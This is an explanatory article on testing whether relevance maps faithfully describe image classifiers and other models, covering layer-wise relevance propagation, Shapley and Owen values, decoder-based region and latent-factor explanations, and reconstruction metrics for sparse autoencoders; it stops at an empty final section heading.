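# Testing Whether Relevance Maps Are Faithful to a Model, from Pixels to Multi-Level Features

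## What is a relevance map, and what does it mean for one to be faithful?

A relevance map, also called an attribution map or saliency map, is a set of scores meant to show how much each part of an input contributed to a given output of a machine-learning model. The input is often a photograph and the parts are pixels or larger patches, so the scores form a heatmap over the picture. Researchers usually use these maps to find out what a model bases its answers on, which they can't learn from its accuracy alone. A map is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes how the model behaved on that input, and a map that looks sensible can still be unfaithful.

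Most of the models discussed here are classifiers. A classifier takes an input and computes a number, the class score, for each class it can assign, such as "horse" or "car". Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe the score as the amount of evidence for or against the class. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. Many networks also convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Relevance maps usually explain the score rather than the probability, because the probability of "horse" can rise when only the score for "car" has fallen, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) point out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

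### A map that anyone can read off

Take a toy classifier that divides a photograph into four regions and measures one thing in each, such as the strength of a texture. It multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds the four products to get the score for "horse".

| Region | Measurement | Weight | Contribution (weight × measurement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Upper right | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
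| Lower left | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Lower right | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Class score | | | 6 |

The last column is a relevance map. The formula has a separate term for every region, so each region's relevance is known exactly. The upper left supplied most of the evidence for "horse", and the lower left counted against it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) uses the signs in the same way. Positive relevance is evidence that the class is present, and negative relevance is evidence that it is absent.

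The lower right has the largest weight but contributed nothing to the score for this photograph. A map of the weights would rank it first. That map would also be accurate, but it would show how much the score would change if the texture in a region grew stronger. Readers easily confuse weights with contributions because both are shown as heatmaps.

A map can be untrustworthy even if its scores add up to the class score. Bach and colleagues give an example, which is easy to repeat with the toy numbers. If we drop the signs of the contributions, we get 6, 2, 2 and 0. Sharing out the score of 6 in those proportions gives 3.6, 1.2, 1.2 and 0. These also add up to 6, but the lower left, which pulled the score down, now appears as evidence for "horse".

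Most linear models also add a constant. If it is −2, the score drops to 4, and the −2 belongs to no region. Bach and colleagues spread the constant evenly across the regions, which gives the lower right a relevance of −0.5 even though its measurement is zero. Even a model this simple therefore requires a choice of convention. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the main families of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of such assumptions.

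### Passing relevance back through a network

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the activations it receives by weights, adds the products, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. After a few layers, the class score is no longer a sum with one term per region, so we can't read each region's contribution from the formula.

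Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Bach and colleagues introduced, handles this one neuron at a time. It takes the class score as the relevance of the output neuron and works backwards. At each neuron it divides the relevance among the inputs in proportion to what each of them put in. For a neuron with relevance R and two inputs, with activations a₁ and a₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, the first input receives

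R₁ = R × a₁w₁ / (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)

and the second receives the rest. Suppose R is 8, the first input puts in 3 and the second puts in 1. The first then gets three quarters of the relevance, which is 6, and the second gets 2. A neuron that feeds several neurons in the layer above collects a share from each and adds them up. The procedure repeats, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels, and the total stays the same at every layer if there are no constant terms to absorb some of it.

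The rule becomes less stable when an input's contribution is negative. If the second input contributes −1, the sum is 2, and the shares become 12 and −4. They still add up to 8, and the minus sign is reasonable because that input lowered the sum. But if the second input contributes −2.9, the sum shrinks to 0.1 and the shares grow to 240 and −232. If the sum is exactly zero, the rule is undefined. Practitioners therefore use variants. One adds a small number to the denominator, and another, described by Samek and colleagues, gives extra weight to positive contributions. Each variant can produce a somewhat different map of the same decision. Bach and colleagues acknowledged this, defining LRP as a set of constraints that several different algorithms can satisfy.

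Three other methods appear often in papers on testing. Gradient maps, which Simonyan and colleagues computed for image networks, score each pixel by how fast the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly, so they generalise the weights in the toy example. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), switches off parts of the input in many random combinations and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on the altered copies, giving more weight to copies close to the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to single predictions. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added to a subset of the other features, taken over all such subsets.

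LRP, LIME and Shapley values all give 6, 2, −2 and 0 on the toy score without a constant when a missing region counts as zero. On deep networks, the methods no longer agree. Sarpong and Commey report that two methods applied to the same prediction frequently match only in their coarse features. Someone with several different maps of one decision needs a way to test which, if any, describes the model.

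### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness and plausibility should be kept separate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other.

"True reasoning process" is an awkward standard, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge when they ask what such a process is and how anyone could compare two of them. More recent work tends to use a more modest standard, such as the model's behaviour, which one can at least observe. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular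 input.

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives a good example of a faithful map that looks wrong. It presents LRP maps for two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local image features statistically. Both scored very well on the test images. For a horse photograph, the network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map put most of its relevance on the lower left corner, away from the animal.

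The corner highlighted in that second map held a source tag, a line of text that appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection and that nobody had noticed before. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of the photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision weakened considerably, while the network's was almost unchanged. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse". The second map, which a reader might well have dismissed as noise, had accurately shown a flaw in the classifier.

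Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created such a case by training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's maps, and three did afterward. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

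The students used the maps to judge the classifier and had no way to judge the maps themselves, so this result doesn't prove that people can recognise a good map by looking at it. Relevance on the snow could mean that the classifier relies on snow or that the map is faulty. Ribeiro and colleagues could tell which because they had rigged the training data, and Lapuschkin and colleagues could because they had altered the pictures and watched the output.

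Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human opinion of an explanation's quality should play no part in tests of faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they argue, they would not need the explanation. They also reject testing faithfulness by whether an explanation helps its users. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's output.

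Jacovi and Goldberg would rather know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than simply call it faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation short of the whole model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. Answering their question requires measurement, for example by removal tests, which take out the features with the most relevance and record how the model's score changes.

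### Two kinds of ground truth

Measuring a map's accuracy would be simple if one had the right answer, or "ground truth", to compare it with. But the term has two meanings, as Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) explain in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. It can mean the features that determine the label in the world, such as the horse in a horse picture. It can also mean the features that influenced the model's prediction, which for the Fisher vector classifier included a line of text.

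A relevance map is a claim about the model, so its faithfulness depends only on which features influenced the model. If maps were graded by how well they overlap with the outline of the horse, the accurate map of the Fisher vector classifier would fail, and a map that colored the horse red regardless of the classifier would pass. The same problem arises whenever a model makes a mistake, because a good explanation has to show what led to the wrong answer, and an annotator's marking of the correct evidence doesn't help with that.

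High accuracy does not show which information a model uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give the example of a network that separates squares from circles. It could recognise a square by its whole shape, its straight lines or only its corners, and any of these would give perfect results. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, where many models can be equally accurate while using different information. Zhang and colleagues also designed a dataset in which objects at the centre and at the edge of the image both mattered to the label, and trained a network on it until it reached 100% accuracy on the training data. Their tests indicated that the network used the objects at the edge and ignored the ones in the centre. Anyone who judged a relevance map by the design of the dataset would have marked a faithful map wrong.

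*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that whether an explanation should describe the model or the data depends on the application, and contrasts credit scoring with biological discovery. A biologist may care about the model only as a way to learn about the genes. A map that describes the data could be more useful to that biologist, but its usefulness would not make it faithful to the model.

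For an ordinary trained network, nobody has the ground truth about how the model decides. Every weight is available and anyone can repeat the arithmetic exactly, but we have no translation of that arithmetic into statements about regions or objects. Samek and colleagues note that an expert could write down the true explanation only by already understanding how the network decides, which is what the explanation was supposed to provide.

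Experiments on the input are useful but limited. The source tag was easy to remove because it sat in a corner, where an editor could cut it out without disturbing the horse. Most features are harder to remove cleanly. Removing a horse's head from a photograph requires putting something in its place, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn that the replacement may introduce artefacts or create an image unlike anything in the training data. The score may then change because of the replacement.

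### What an unfaithful map costs

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, trained a COVID-19 classifier for chest X-rays on top of PubMedCLIP, an existing medical image model. They combined 2,597 scans without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 scans from a more varied public collection. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative scans in the public collection. An extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar indicated that these errors arose because PubMedCLIP was matching COVID-positive scans by text-like annotations printed on them.

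A developer with that map knows to deal with the text. If the map had put the relevance on the lungs instead, the developer might have spent months collecting better lung images, and a clinician would have had a reason to trust a bad diagnosis. Loan applicants in the United States also depend on faithful explanations. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the law requires a lender who refuses a loan to give the applicant the principal reasons, and that companies have begun to propose explanation methods for generating those notices. An applicant who receives an unfaithful reason may work for a year to fix something that had no part in the refusal.

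## How is relevance assigned to image regions and latent factors instead of pixels?

A pixel-level relevance map for a 224 by 224 image, a common input size for image networks, contains 50,176 scores. Readers look for clusters of bright pixels, decide that one cluster is an ear, and conclude that the classifier used the ear. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, object that this leaves people with much of the interpretive work. They propose assigning relevance directly to middle-level features, which can be parts of the input, such as ears or wings, or more abstract properties, such as shape or viewpoint.

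Whether a relevance map is useful can depend on the unit it scores. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) applied LRP to a network that classified a speaker's sex from the raw waveform of a voice recording. The map over points in time spread relevance fairly evenly across the loud parts, and they could not tell from it how the network decided. They then converted the same relevance into scores for frequencies. These scores were concentrated at a fundamental frequency between 180 and 200 hertz, which is typical of female voices, and at its harmonics.

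LIME also scores image regions, but its linear model may behave differently from the classifier. Other methods search the classifier's layers for concepts that people would recognise. Apicella and colleagues worry that this is circular, because the concepts depend on the classifier they are supposed to explain. They extract features from the image without using the classifier, but the classifier may not use those features. For example, if it responds to the contour between a horse and the sky, a map that scores only the "horse" and "sky" regions splits that evidence between them instead of scoring the contour itself.

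### Stacking a decoder on the classifier

Apicella and colleagues build on the autoencoder, which is a pair of functions. An encoder turns the image into a code, a list of numbers, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. If each number in the code stands for a feature that a person can recognise, the relevance of the number is the relevance of the feature. The procedure has three steps:

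1. Encode the image.
2. Connect the decoder's output to the classifier's input. The combined model takes a code and returns class scores.
3. Run the combined model on the image's code, then propagate relevance from the class score back through the classifier to the pixels, and on through the decoder to the code.

If the decoder doesn't rebuild the image perfectly, a fixed correction supplies what is missing, so the classifier still receives the original image. The classifier needs no retraining. Any relevance method that works on both the classifier and the decoder is suitable, and Apicella and colleagues used LRP. Vielhaben and colleagues use nearly the same construction for sound. Their decoder is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns frequencies back into a waveform exactly, and they only have to propagate relevance through one more layer than usual.

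### Regions as a network of zeros and ones

A segmentation algorithm divides an image into regions but doesn't provide a decoder, so Apicella and colleagues construct one. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 5, 3, 2 and 4, and the algorithm puts the first two in region P, the third in Q and the fourth in R. At a coarser level, P and Q form region A, and R alone forms region B.

The decoder has one input for each coarse region. The code is a vector of ones, here (1, 1), which means that every region is present. The first layer connects each coarse region to the smaller regions inside it with weight 1 and to all others with weight 0, so it outputs 1 for each of P, Q and R. The last layer connects each small region to its own pixels, with the pixel values as weights. These are 5 and 3 for P, 2 for Q, and 4 for R, so the output is 5, 3, 2 and 4, which is the original image.

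The procedure builds this decoder anew for each image, without training, and stores the image in the weights of the last layer. The code is all ones for every image.

Apicella and colleagues tried a flat version with a single segmentation and a hierarchical version with three nested ones. Their segmentation algorithm guarantees that every contour at a coarse level stays in the same place at all finer levels, so each coarse region is an exact union of smaller ones. The classifier was VGG16, a widely used image network. The images were animals and vehicles from the STL-10 dataset and face photographs collected at Aberdeen.

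A reader of a nested explanation picks the most relevant coarse region, then the most relevant region inside it, and so on. VGG16 labelled one dog a poodle, although it was clearly another breed, and the nested regions highlighted a wig on the dog. In another picture, it labelled a cat a bow tie, and the regions highlighted the cat's head near the neck of a shirt. Both explanations of the errors are plausible, but Apicella and colleagues reached them by looking at the maps, and they say only that the wig "probably" misled the classifier.

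### Does a region's relevance equal the sum of its parts?

With LRP's basic rule it does, and the proof is short. Suppose a pixel has value x and LRP has given it relevance R. In the decoder, only one region feeds that pixel, with an activation of 1 and a weight of x. The region's share of the pixel's relevance is therefore

(1 × x) / (1 × x) = 1

and it collects all of R. The same happens at every other pixel in the region, so the region's relevance is the sum of its pixels' relevance. One layer further back, each small region has a single parent, connected with weight 1, and the parent's share is again 1. A parent's relevance is thus the sum of its children's, and also the sum over all the pixels inside it.

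A pixel with value zero makes the fraction 0/0. Vielhaben and colleagues meet the same problem with sound and treat 0/0 as zero. This loses no relevance, because the basic rule gives none to an input of zero.

One could therefore get the same result without the decoder by computing an ordinary LRP map and adding up the scores in each region. The region map thus contains no information about the classifier that the pixel map lacks, and any error in the pixel map carries over. Summing can also mislead in new ways. A region with 50 units of evidence for the class and 48 against gets a relevance of 2 and looks unimportant, unless its subregions happen to separate the positive evidence from the negative. Summing also favors large regions. A sky of 20,000 pixels with a relevance of 0.001 each gets 20, while an eye of 100 pixels with 0.1 each gets 10.

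Apicella and colleagues didn't use the basic rule, however. They used the alpha-beta rule, one of the more stable variants from Bach and colleagues, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. For a neuron with relevance R, an input receives

R × (α × its share of the positive contributions + β × its share of the negative contributions)

where α and β add up to 1. A common choice is α = 2 and β = −1. If R is 8 and the two inputs contribute 3 and −1, the positive input receives 16 and the negative one −8, which still makes 8.

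That balance depends on the neuron having contributions of both signs. In the segmentation decoder, every unit has only one input that isn't zero. If this input contributes positively, there is no negative contribution to receive the β part, and αR goes down instead of R. If it contributes negatively, βR goes down. (This again counts 0/0 as zero.)

Between levels of regions, every contribution is +1, so a parent's relevance is α times the sum of its children's. With α = 2, the total doubles at each step. If all pixel values are positive, the coarsest of three levels has eight times the total relevance of the pixels. The ranking within a level doesn't change, because every region's relevance is multiplied by the same factor.

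Negative pixel values cause a more serious error because they can reverse the ranking of two regions. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour first, which makes dark pixels negative. Suppose one region has a positive pixel with relevance 3 and a negative pixel with relevance 2, and another region has only positive pixels, with a total relevance of 3. The sums are 5 and 3, but with α = 2 and β = −1, the first region gets 6 − 2 = 4 and the second gets 6. With α = 1 and β = 0, regions add up correctly from level to level, but they lose the relevance of every negative pixel.

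Under the alpha-beta rule, a region's score equals the sum of its pixels' scores only if α is 1 and no pixel with relevance has a negative value. Apicella and colleagues give no values for α and β, so readers can't assume that their region scores are sums of pixel scores.

The problem is easy to avoid, because LRP allows a different rule in each layer. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) presents Zennit, a program that lets users assign rules this way. The basic rule is safe in the segmentation decoder, because each unit there has a single input and nothing can cancel. Users could apply it there and keep the alpha-beta rule for the classifier.

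The choice of rule matters even for layers that don't affect the classifier's output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes an extreme example, in which an extra linear layer leaves a network's outputs exactly the same because the contributions of the added neurons cancel in the next layer. LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 follows only the positive contributions, so adding the layer moved nearly all the relevance to parts of the image that had no connection to the output.

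### Ten latent factors

The third version of the framework uses latent factors as features instead of image regions. These factors come from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns from many images to compress each one into a few numbers, the latent factors, and to rebuild it from them. Apicella and colleagues used a variant, the β-VAE, that encourages each factor to capture a separate property. They trained it with ten factors on part of the Aberdeen face collection. For each photograph, LRP then gave each of the ten factors a relevance score.

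Readers can't interpret a high relevance score for a latent factor without knowing what the factor controls. To find out, Apicella and colleagues varied the two most relevant factors while holding the others fixed, then decoded the results into faces. Hair length and hair style seemed to change. This method leaves some of the interpretation to the reader, who has to compare the generated faces and name the property that changes.

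The addition rule for regions doesn't apply to these latent factors because no group of pixels belongs to any one of them. Each factor can affect every pixel, so the decoder divides a pixel's relevance among all ten.

In LRP, a factor whose value is zero gets no relevance, whatever its weight. For a region, zero means that its pixels are blank, but for a latent factor, zero is roughly the middle of the range, because training pulls the codes towards it. If a factor measured hair length, for instance, a face with medium-length hair could get no relevance for hair length even if the classifier relied on it heavily.

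### Owen values: the grouping becomes part of the answer

The other main approach hides regions and records how the class score changes. It starts from the Shapley value, which is infeasible for pixels because n features require the scores of 2ⁿ subsets. In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a variant for players grouped in advance. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) gives its formula, which averages a feature's effect only over combinations where every other group is entirely present or absent. Any combination of the other features in the feature's own group may be present.

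For example, suppose an image has three regions, a, b and c, and the score is 1 if c is visible together with at least one of a and b, and 0 otherwise. The regions can be revealed one at a time in six possible orders, and in each order the region that raises the score to 1 gets the credit. Region c gets it in abc, acb, bac and bca, region a in cab, and region b in cba. The Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for a, 1/6 for b and 2/3 for c.

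The Owen value uses only the orders in which members of the same group are adjacent. If a and b are in one group, this rules out acb and bca. Of the four remaining orders, c gets the credit in two, and a and b in one each.

| Grouping | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| {a, b} and {c} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {a, c} and {b} | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

All rows use the same model and differ only in the grouping. In the last row, b gets nothing and a gets a quarter, although the two are interchangeable in the model. Region b can change the score only when c is visible and a is hidden, and the grouping never allows that combination.

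All three rows add up to 1, and each follows correctly from its definition. Someone who sees only the last row might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores b. With LRP and the basic rule, regrouping pixels changes the totals but not each pixel's relevance. With Owen values, regrouping can change the pixels' relevance, so a reader needs to know the grouping to interpret the map.

### ShapBPT: a tree that follows the colours

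Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, compute Owen values on a tree in which every region splits in two until only single pixels remain. To find the relevance of a pixel, start with the whole image and follow the branch that contains the pixel. Let T be the current region and Q the part of the image outside T that is visible. If T splits into T₁ and T₂, and the pixel lies in T₁, then

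Ω(Q, T) = ½ Ω(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ω(Q, T₁)

The relevance of one half of a region is the average over two cases, one with the other half visible and one with it hidden. When a region can't be split further, the recursion stops and divides the change in score from revealing that region equally among its pixels.

We can check this on the three regions, using a tree that first separates {a, b} from {c} and then a from b. If c is visible, revealing a adds 0 when b is visible and 1 when b is hidden, for an average of ½. If c is hidden, revealing a adds nothing. The average of ½ and 0 is ¼, which matches the table.

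Each split requires two new runs of the classifier and leaves four smaller problems, because each half has to be examined both with the other half visible and with it hidden. A full tree of depth d therefore takes 2(4ᵈ − 1)/3 runs, which grows as 4ᵈ. (The appendix to *ShapBPT* has d − 1 in the exponent, but this slip doesn't affect the rate of growth.) The total is 42 runs at depth 3 and 699,050 at depth 10. Separating all the pixels of a 224 by 224 image takes a depth of about 16 and nearly three billion runs.

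Rashid and colleagues set a limit of 100, 500 or 1,000 runs and keep splitting the region with the largest total relevance until they reach that limit. All the pixels in an unsplit region get the same score, so the map is finer in some places than in others. A region with strong evidence both for and against the class may have a total near zero and never be split.

Since so few splits are affordable, the shape of the tree matters a great deal. The standard SHAP software, which grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, halves rectangles along their longer side and may cut straight through a horse. ShapBPT builds its tree from the bottom up. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

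(range of colours)² × area × √perimeter

measured on the merged region. The colour term keeps unlike regions apart, and the area term stops one region from swallowing its neighbours too early. Rashid and colleagues reason that pixels with similar colours in a compact shape will probably have similar Shapley values.

That is a guess about the classifier, and the tree is built without running it. With a small budget, every boundary in the map is a boundary in the tree, and the tree follows the colours of the photograph. A crisp outline around the horse therefore comes partly from the photograph and doesn't show that the classifier recognised the horse's shape.

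### O-Shap and the dummy axiom

In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) give a theoretical reason to prefer Owen values for images. Shapley values satisfy the dummy axiom, which assigns zero relevance to any feature that never changes the score, whichever other features are present. They argue that this is wrong for convolutional networks, whose filters respond to patches of neighbouring pixels. Removing one pixel may change nothing if its neighbours remain, so they say every pixel in the patch would get about zero relevance, even though the filter depends on the patch as a whole.

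The argument fails because a group of pixels can't change the score if none of its members ever does. If we start from any version of the image and reveal such a group one pixel at a time, each step adds zero, so the whole group adds zero.

The pixels that Zhou and colleagues describe do change the score in images where enough of their neighbours are hidden, so the dummy axiom doesn't apply to them and the Shapley value gives them credit. For example, region a in the three-region example changes nothing while b is visible, but its Shapley value is still 1/6. Switching to Owen values also wouldn't remove the dummy axiom, because Owen's axioms include it for single features, as He and colleagues note.

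Zhou and colleagues replace the axiom with a weaker one for whole groups, and state that the Owen value is the only method that satisfies it together with three other axioms. But they omit Owen's requirement that two groups with equal effects receive equal totals, and without it other methods also satisfy all four axioms. One such method reveals the groups in a fixed order, credits each group with the change it causes, and divides that credit equally among the group's members. On the three regions, with {a, b} revealed first, this method gives 0, 0 and 1.

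Arranging features in a tree reduces computation. Zhou and colleagues give the example of 50 features, which have about 10¹⁵ subsets. If the features form a tree that branches into 2, then 5, then 5, the number of combinations falls to 4,096.

### A consistency condition between levels

Zhou and colleagues also set a condition for a good tree of regions. If the classifier recognises a category in a small region, it must also recognise that category in every larger region that contains it. For example, if it recognises a dog from the face alone, it must also recognise a dog when the region includes the face and its surroundings.

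Zhou and colleagues take this condition, the "positive T-property", from *Deep Hierarchical Semantic Segmentation* (2022), where it applies to classes and superclasses. For example, a pixel labelled "dog" must also be labelled "animal", because dogs are animals by definition. But a classifier isn't guaranteed to respond consistently to a region and to a larger region around it. Zhou and colleagues point out that background clutter can weaken the response, and they conclude that a tree of rectangles may violate the condition.

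O-Shap is meant to satisfy it. It finds small segments by edge detection, runs the classifier on each one with the rest of the image masked, and merges neighbours with similar scores. It repeats this until the whole image is one region, usually after four or five levels. The resulting tree depends on the classifier, unlike ShapBPT's.

The proof that O-Shap's trees satisfy the condition assumes that a merged region's score is roughly the average of its parts' scores, which isn't true of every classifier. For example, if a classifier detects whether a picture contains exactly one coin, two neighbouring segments with a coin each both score 1 on their own, so O-Shap merges them, and the merged region scores 0. The condition is easy to test on a particular tree, though, because it takes only one run of the classifier per region.

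## What do reconstruction and unchanged classifier output show about an explanation?

If the decoder leaves out something the classifier used, no feature in a relevance map over regions or latent factors can receive relevance for it. Readers of such a map therefore need to know how closely the decoder reconstructs the image, whether the classifier's output on the reconstruction matches its output on the original, and how much of the relevance reaches the features.

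A good result on one of these checks doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Suppose a decoder rebuilds a horse photograph perfectly except for the source tag in the corner, which takes up 1% of the pixels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.5 at each of those pixels gives a mean squared error of 0.0025. The "horse" score from the Fisher vector classifier that relied on the tag would still drop sharply. Another decoder might darken the whole picture by 0.1. Its mean squared error would be 0.01, four times as large, but the output of many classifiers would hardly change.

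### With the residual, every decoder matches

The segmentation decoder returns the original image, so the classifier's output can't change. Regions drawn at random would score just as well, so a perfect score is not evidence that the regions suit the image or the classifier.

A variational autoencoder doesn't have this guarantee. Ten numbers are too few to store a photograph of a face, and the decoder returns an approximation. Apicella and colleagues make up the difference with the residual,

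r = x − D(h)

where x is the original image, h is its code and D(h) is the decoder's picture. They store r as the biases of an extra layer whose weights are all zero, and add that layer's output to the decoder's. The classifier then receives

D(h) + r = D(h) + x − D(h) = x

The residual is the photograph minus whatever the decoder draws, so adding the two together always restores the photograph. The classifier's output is then exactly the same as for the original. This would be true even if the decoder drew a black square for every face, because the residual would then be the whole photograph.

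| Decoder | Rebuilds the image? | Output matches with the residual? | Output matches without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Exactly | Yes | Yes |
| Variational autoencoder | Approximately | Yes | Unknown until measured |
| Black square for every input | No | Yes | Only by accident |

Adding the residual is reasonable because the aim is to explain the classifier's output for the real photograph. But the resulting match is not evidence that the latent factors capture what the classifier used.

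The match also holds only for the original code. If someone changes a factor that controls hair length, the decoder draws different hair, but the residual still contains the fine detail of the old hair. Apicella and colleagues' general algorithm defines the residual as a function of the code. Taken literally, this definition would restore the original photograph for every code, so changing a factor could never affect the output. Their implementation avoids this by keeping the residual constant.

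### Splitting the relevance of one pixel

Relevance propagation can expose a useless decoder that the output match conceals. Take a pixel with value 1.0 and relevance 10. The decoder supplies 0.6 of the value and the residual supplies the other 0.4. LRP's basic rule divides the relevance in the same proportions:

- decoder: 10 × 0.6 / 1.0 = 6
- residual: 10 × 0.4 / 1.0 = 4

The 6 units of relevance assigned to the reconstruction continue through the decoder to the latent factors. The other 4 stay with the residual, which belongs to no factor, so a chart of the ten factors' scores would leave them out. With the black-square decoder, all 10 units would stay with the residual.

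What matters is how much relevance reaches the factors, which may be less than the 6 that enters the decoder, because the decoder usually has constants of its own. A decoder that drew the same average face for every code might also supply 0.6 at this pixel, but it would do so entirely through its constants, and no relevance would reach the factors.

The result also depends on how the software treats constants. Bach and colleagues spread the constant of a linear model over its inputs. Doing the same here would return the residual's 4 to the decoder, and the map would look complete. A paper that reports the residual's share therefore has to state its rule for constants.

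The residual's relevance can also cancel across pixels when its signs differ. Suppose a second pixel also has value 1.0 and relevance 10, but the decoder overshoots to 1.4, so the residual is −0.4. The decoder then receives relevance 14 and the residual −4. The residual's relevance adds up to zero over the two pixels, although the residual changed both of them. Adding absolute values instead gives the residual 8 out of 28, or about 29%.

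### What a paper should report

These examples suggest three figures for any explanation that uses a learned decoder:

1. The reconstruction error, compared with that of a trivial decoder that always returns the average training image.
2. The classifier's output on D(h) alone, without the residual. This should include both how often the predicted class stays the same and how far the class score moves.
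3. The share of relevance that the residual and the decoder's constants absorb, in absolute values.

Checking only whether the predicted class stays the same is a weak test when there are few classes. The face classifier in the experiment by Apicella and colleagues has only two, male and female. If a decoder returned the same face for every input, the classifier's prediction would still match the original on about half of a balanced set.

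Apicella and colleagues report none of these figures for their face autoencoder. Without the residual's share, readers can't tell whether the ten factors account for most of the classifier's evidence or a small part. A decoder with so few factors probably loses fine detail such as skin texture, which a classifier may well use.

Good figures would still not show that the map is faithful. If someone shuffled the relevance scores among the ten factors, all three figures would stay the same, because they measure how much of the evidence the factors could account for, not whether the relevance method divided it correctly among them. Single pixels used as features would also pass every check perfectly, although middle-level explanations are meant to replace them.

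### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study language models have the same problem with internal activations. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds that list as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features, with only a few active at a time. There are usually many more features than numbers in the list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, whereas a single neuron may respond to several unrelated ones.

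O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, give formulas for two common measures of quality. The first is explained variance:

1 − (variance of the reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the autoencoder does no better than always returning the average activation.

The other measure, loss recovered, tests the model's output. The researcher replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstruction, runs the rest of the model, and measures its loss. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The formula is

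1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

where "loss with zeros" is the loss after setting all the activations at that layer to zero. If the loss is 8.0 with zeros, 3.0 originally and 3.2 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder recovers 1 − 0.2/5.0 = 0.96 of the loss.

This is a real test of output consistency, because the residual is not added back. But the zeroed baseline inflates the score, because zeroing a layer can destroy most of the information that later layers need. With natural logarithms, a loss of 8.0 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 3,000 for the correct token, and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. An autoencoder that raised the loss from 3.0 to 4.0 would cut the typical probability of the correct token by nearly two thirds and still score 0.80.

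A stricter baseline would replace each activation with the average activation. If that gave a loss of 5.0, the two autoencoders would score 0.90 and 0.50 instead of 0.96 and 0.80. The increase in loss itself, 0.2 or 1.0, doesn't depend on the baseline, so papers should report it too.

Scores of this form predate their use with sparse autoencoders. In 2020, Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score for concept-based explanations. It measures how accurately one can predict the labels from the concept scores alone, on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and the original model gets 1. If guessing is right 10% of the time, the model 90%, and predictions from the concept scores 74%, completeness is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.8.

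Some papers measure faithfulness by how well a reconstruction preserves the model's output. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses loss recovered to assess "model faithfulness". A high score shows that the reconstruction keeps information the model needs for its predictions, but the model may organise that information quite differently from the autoencoder.

### When good reconstruction breaks the model

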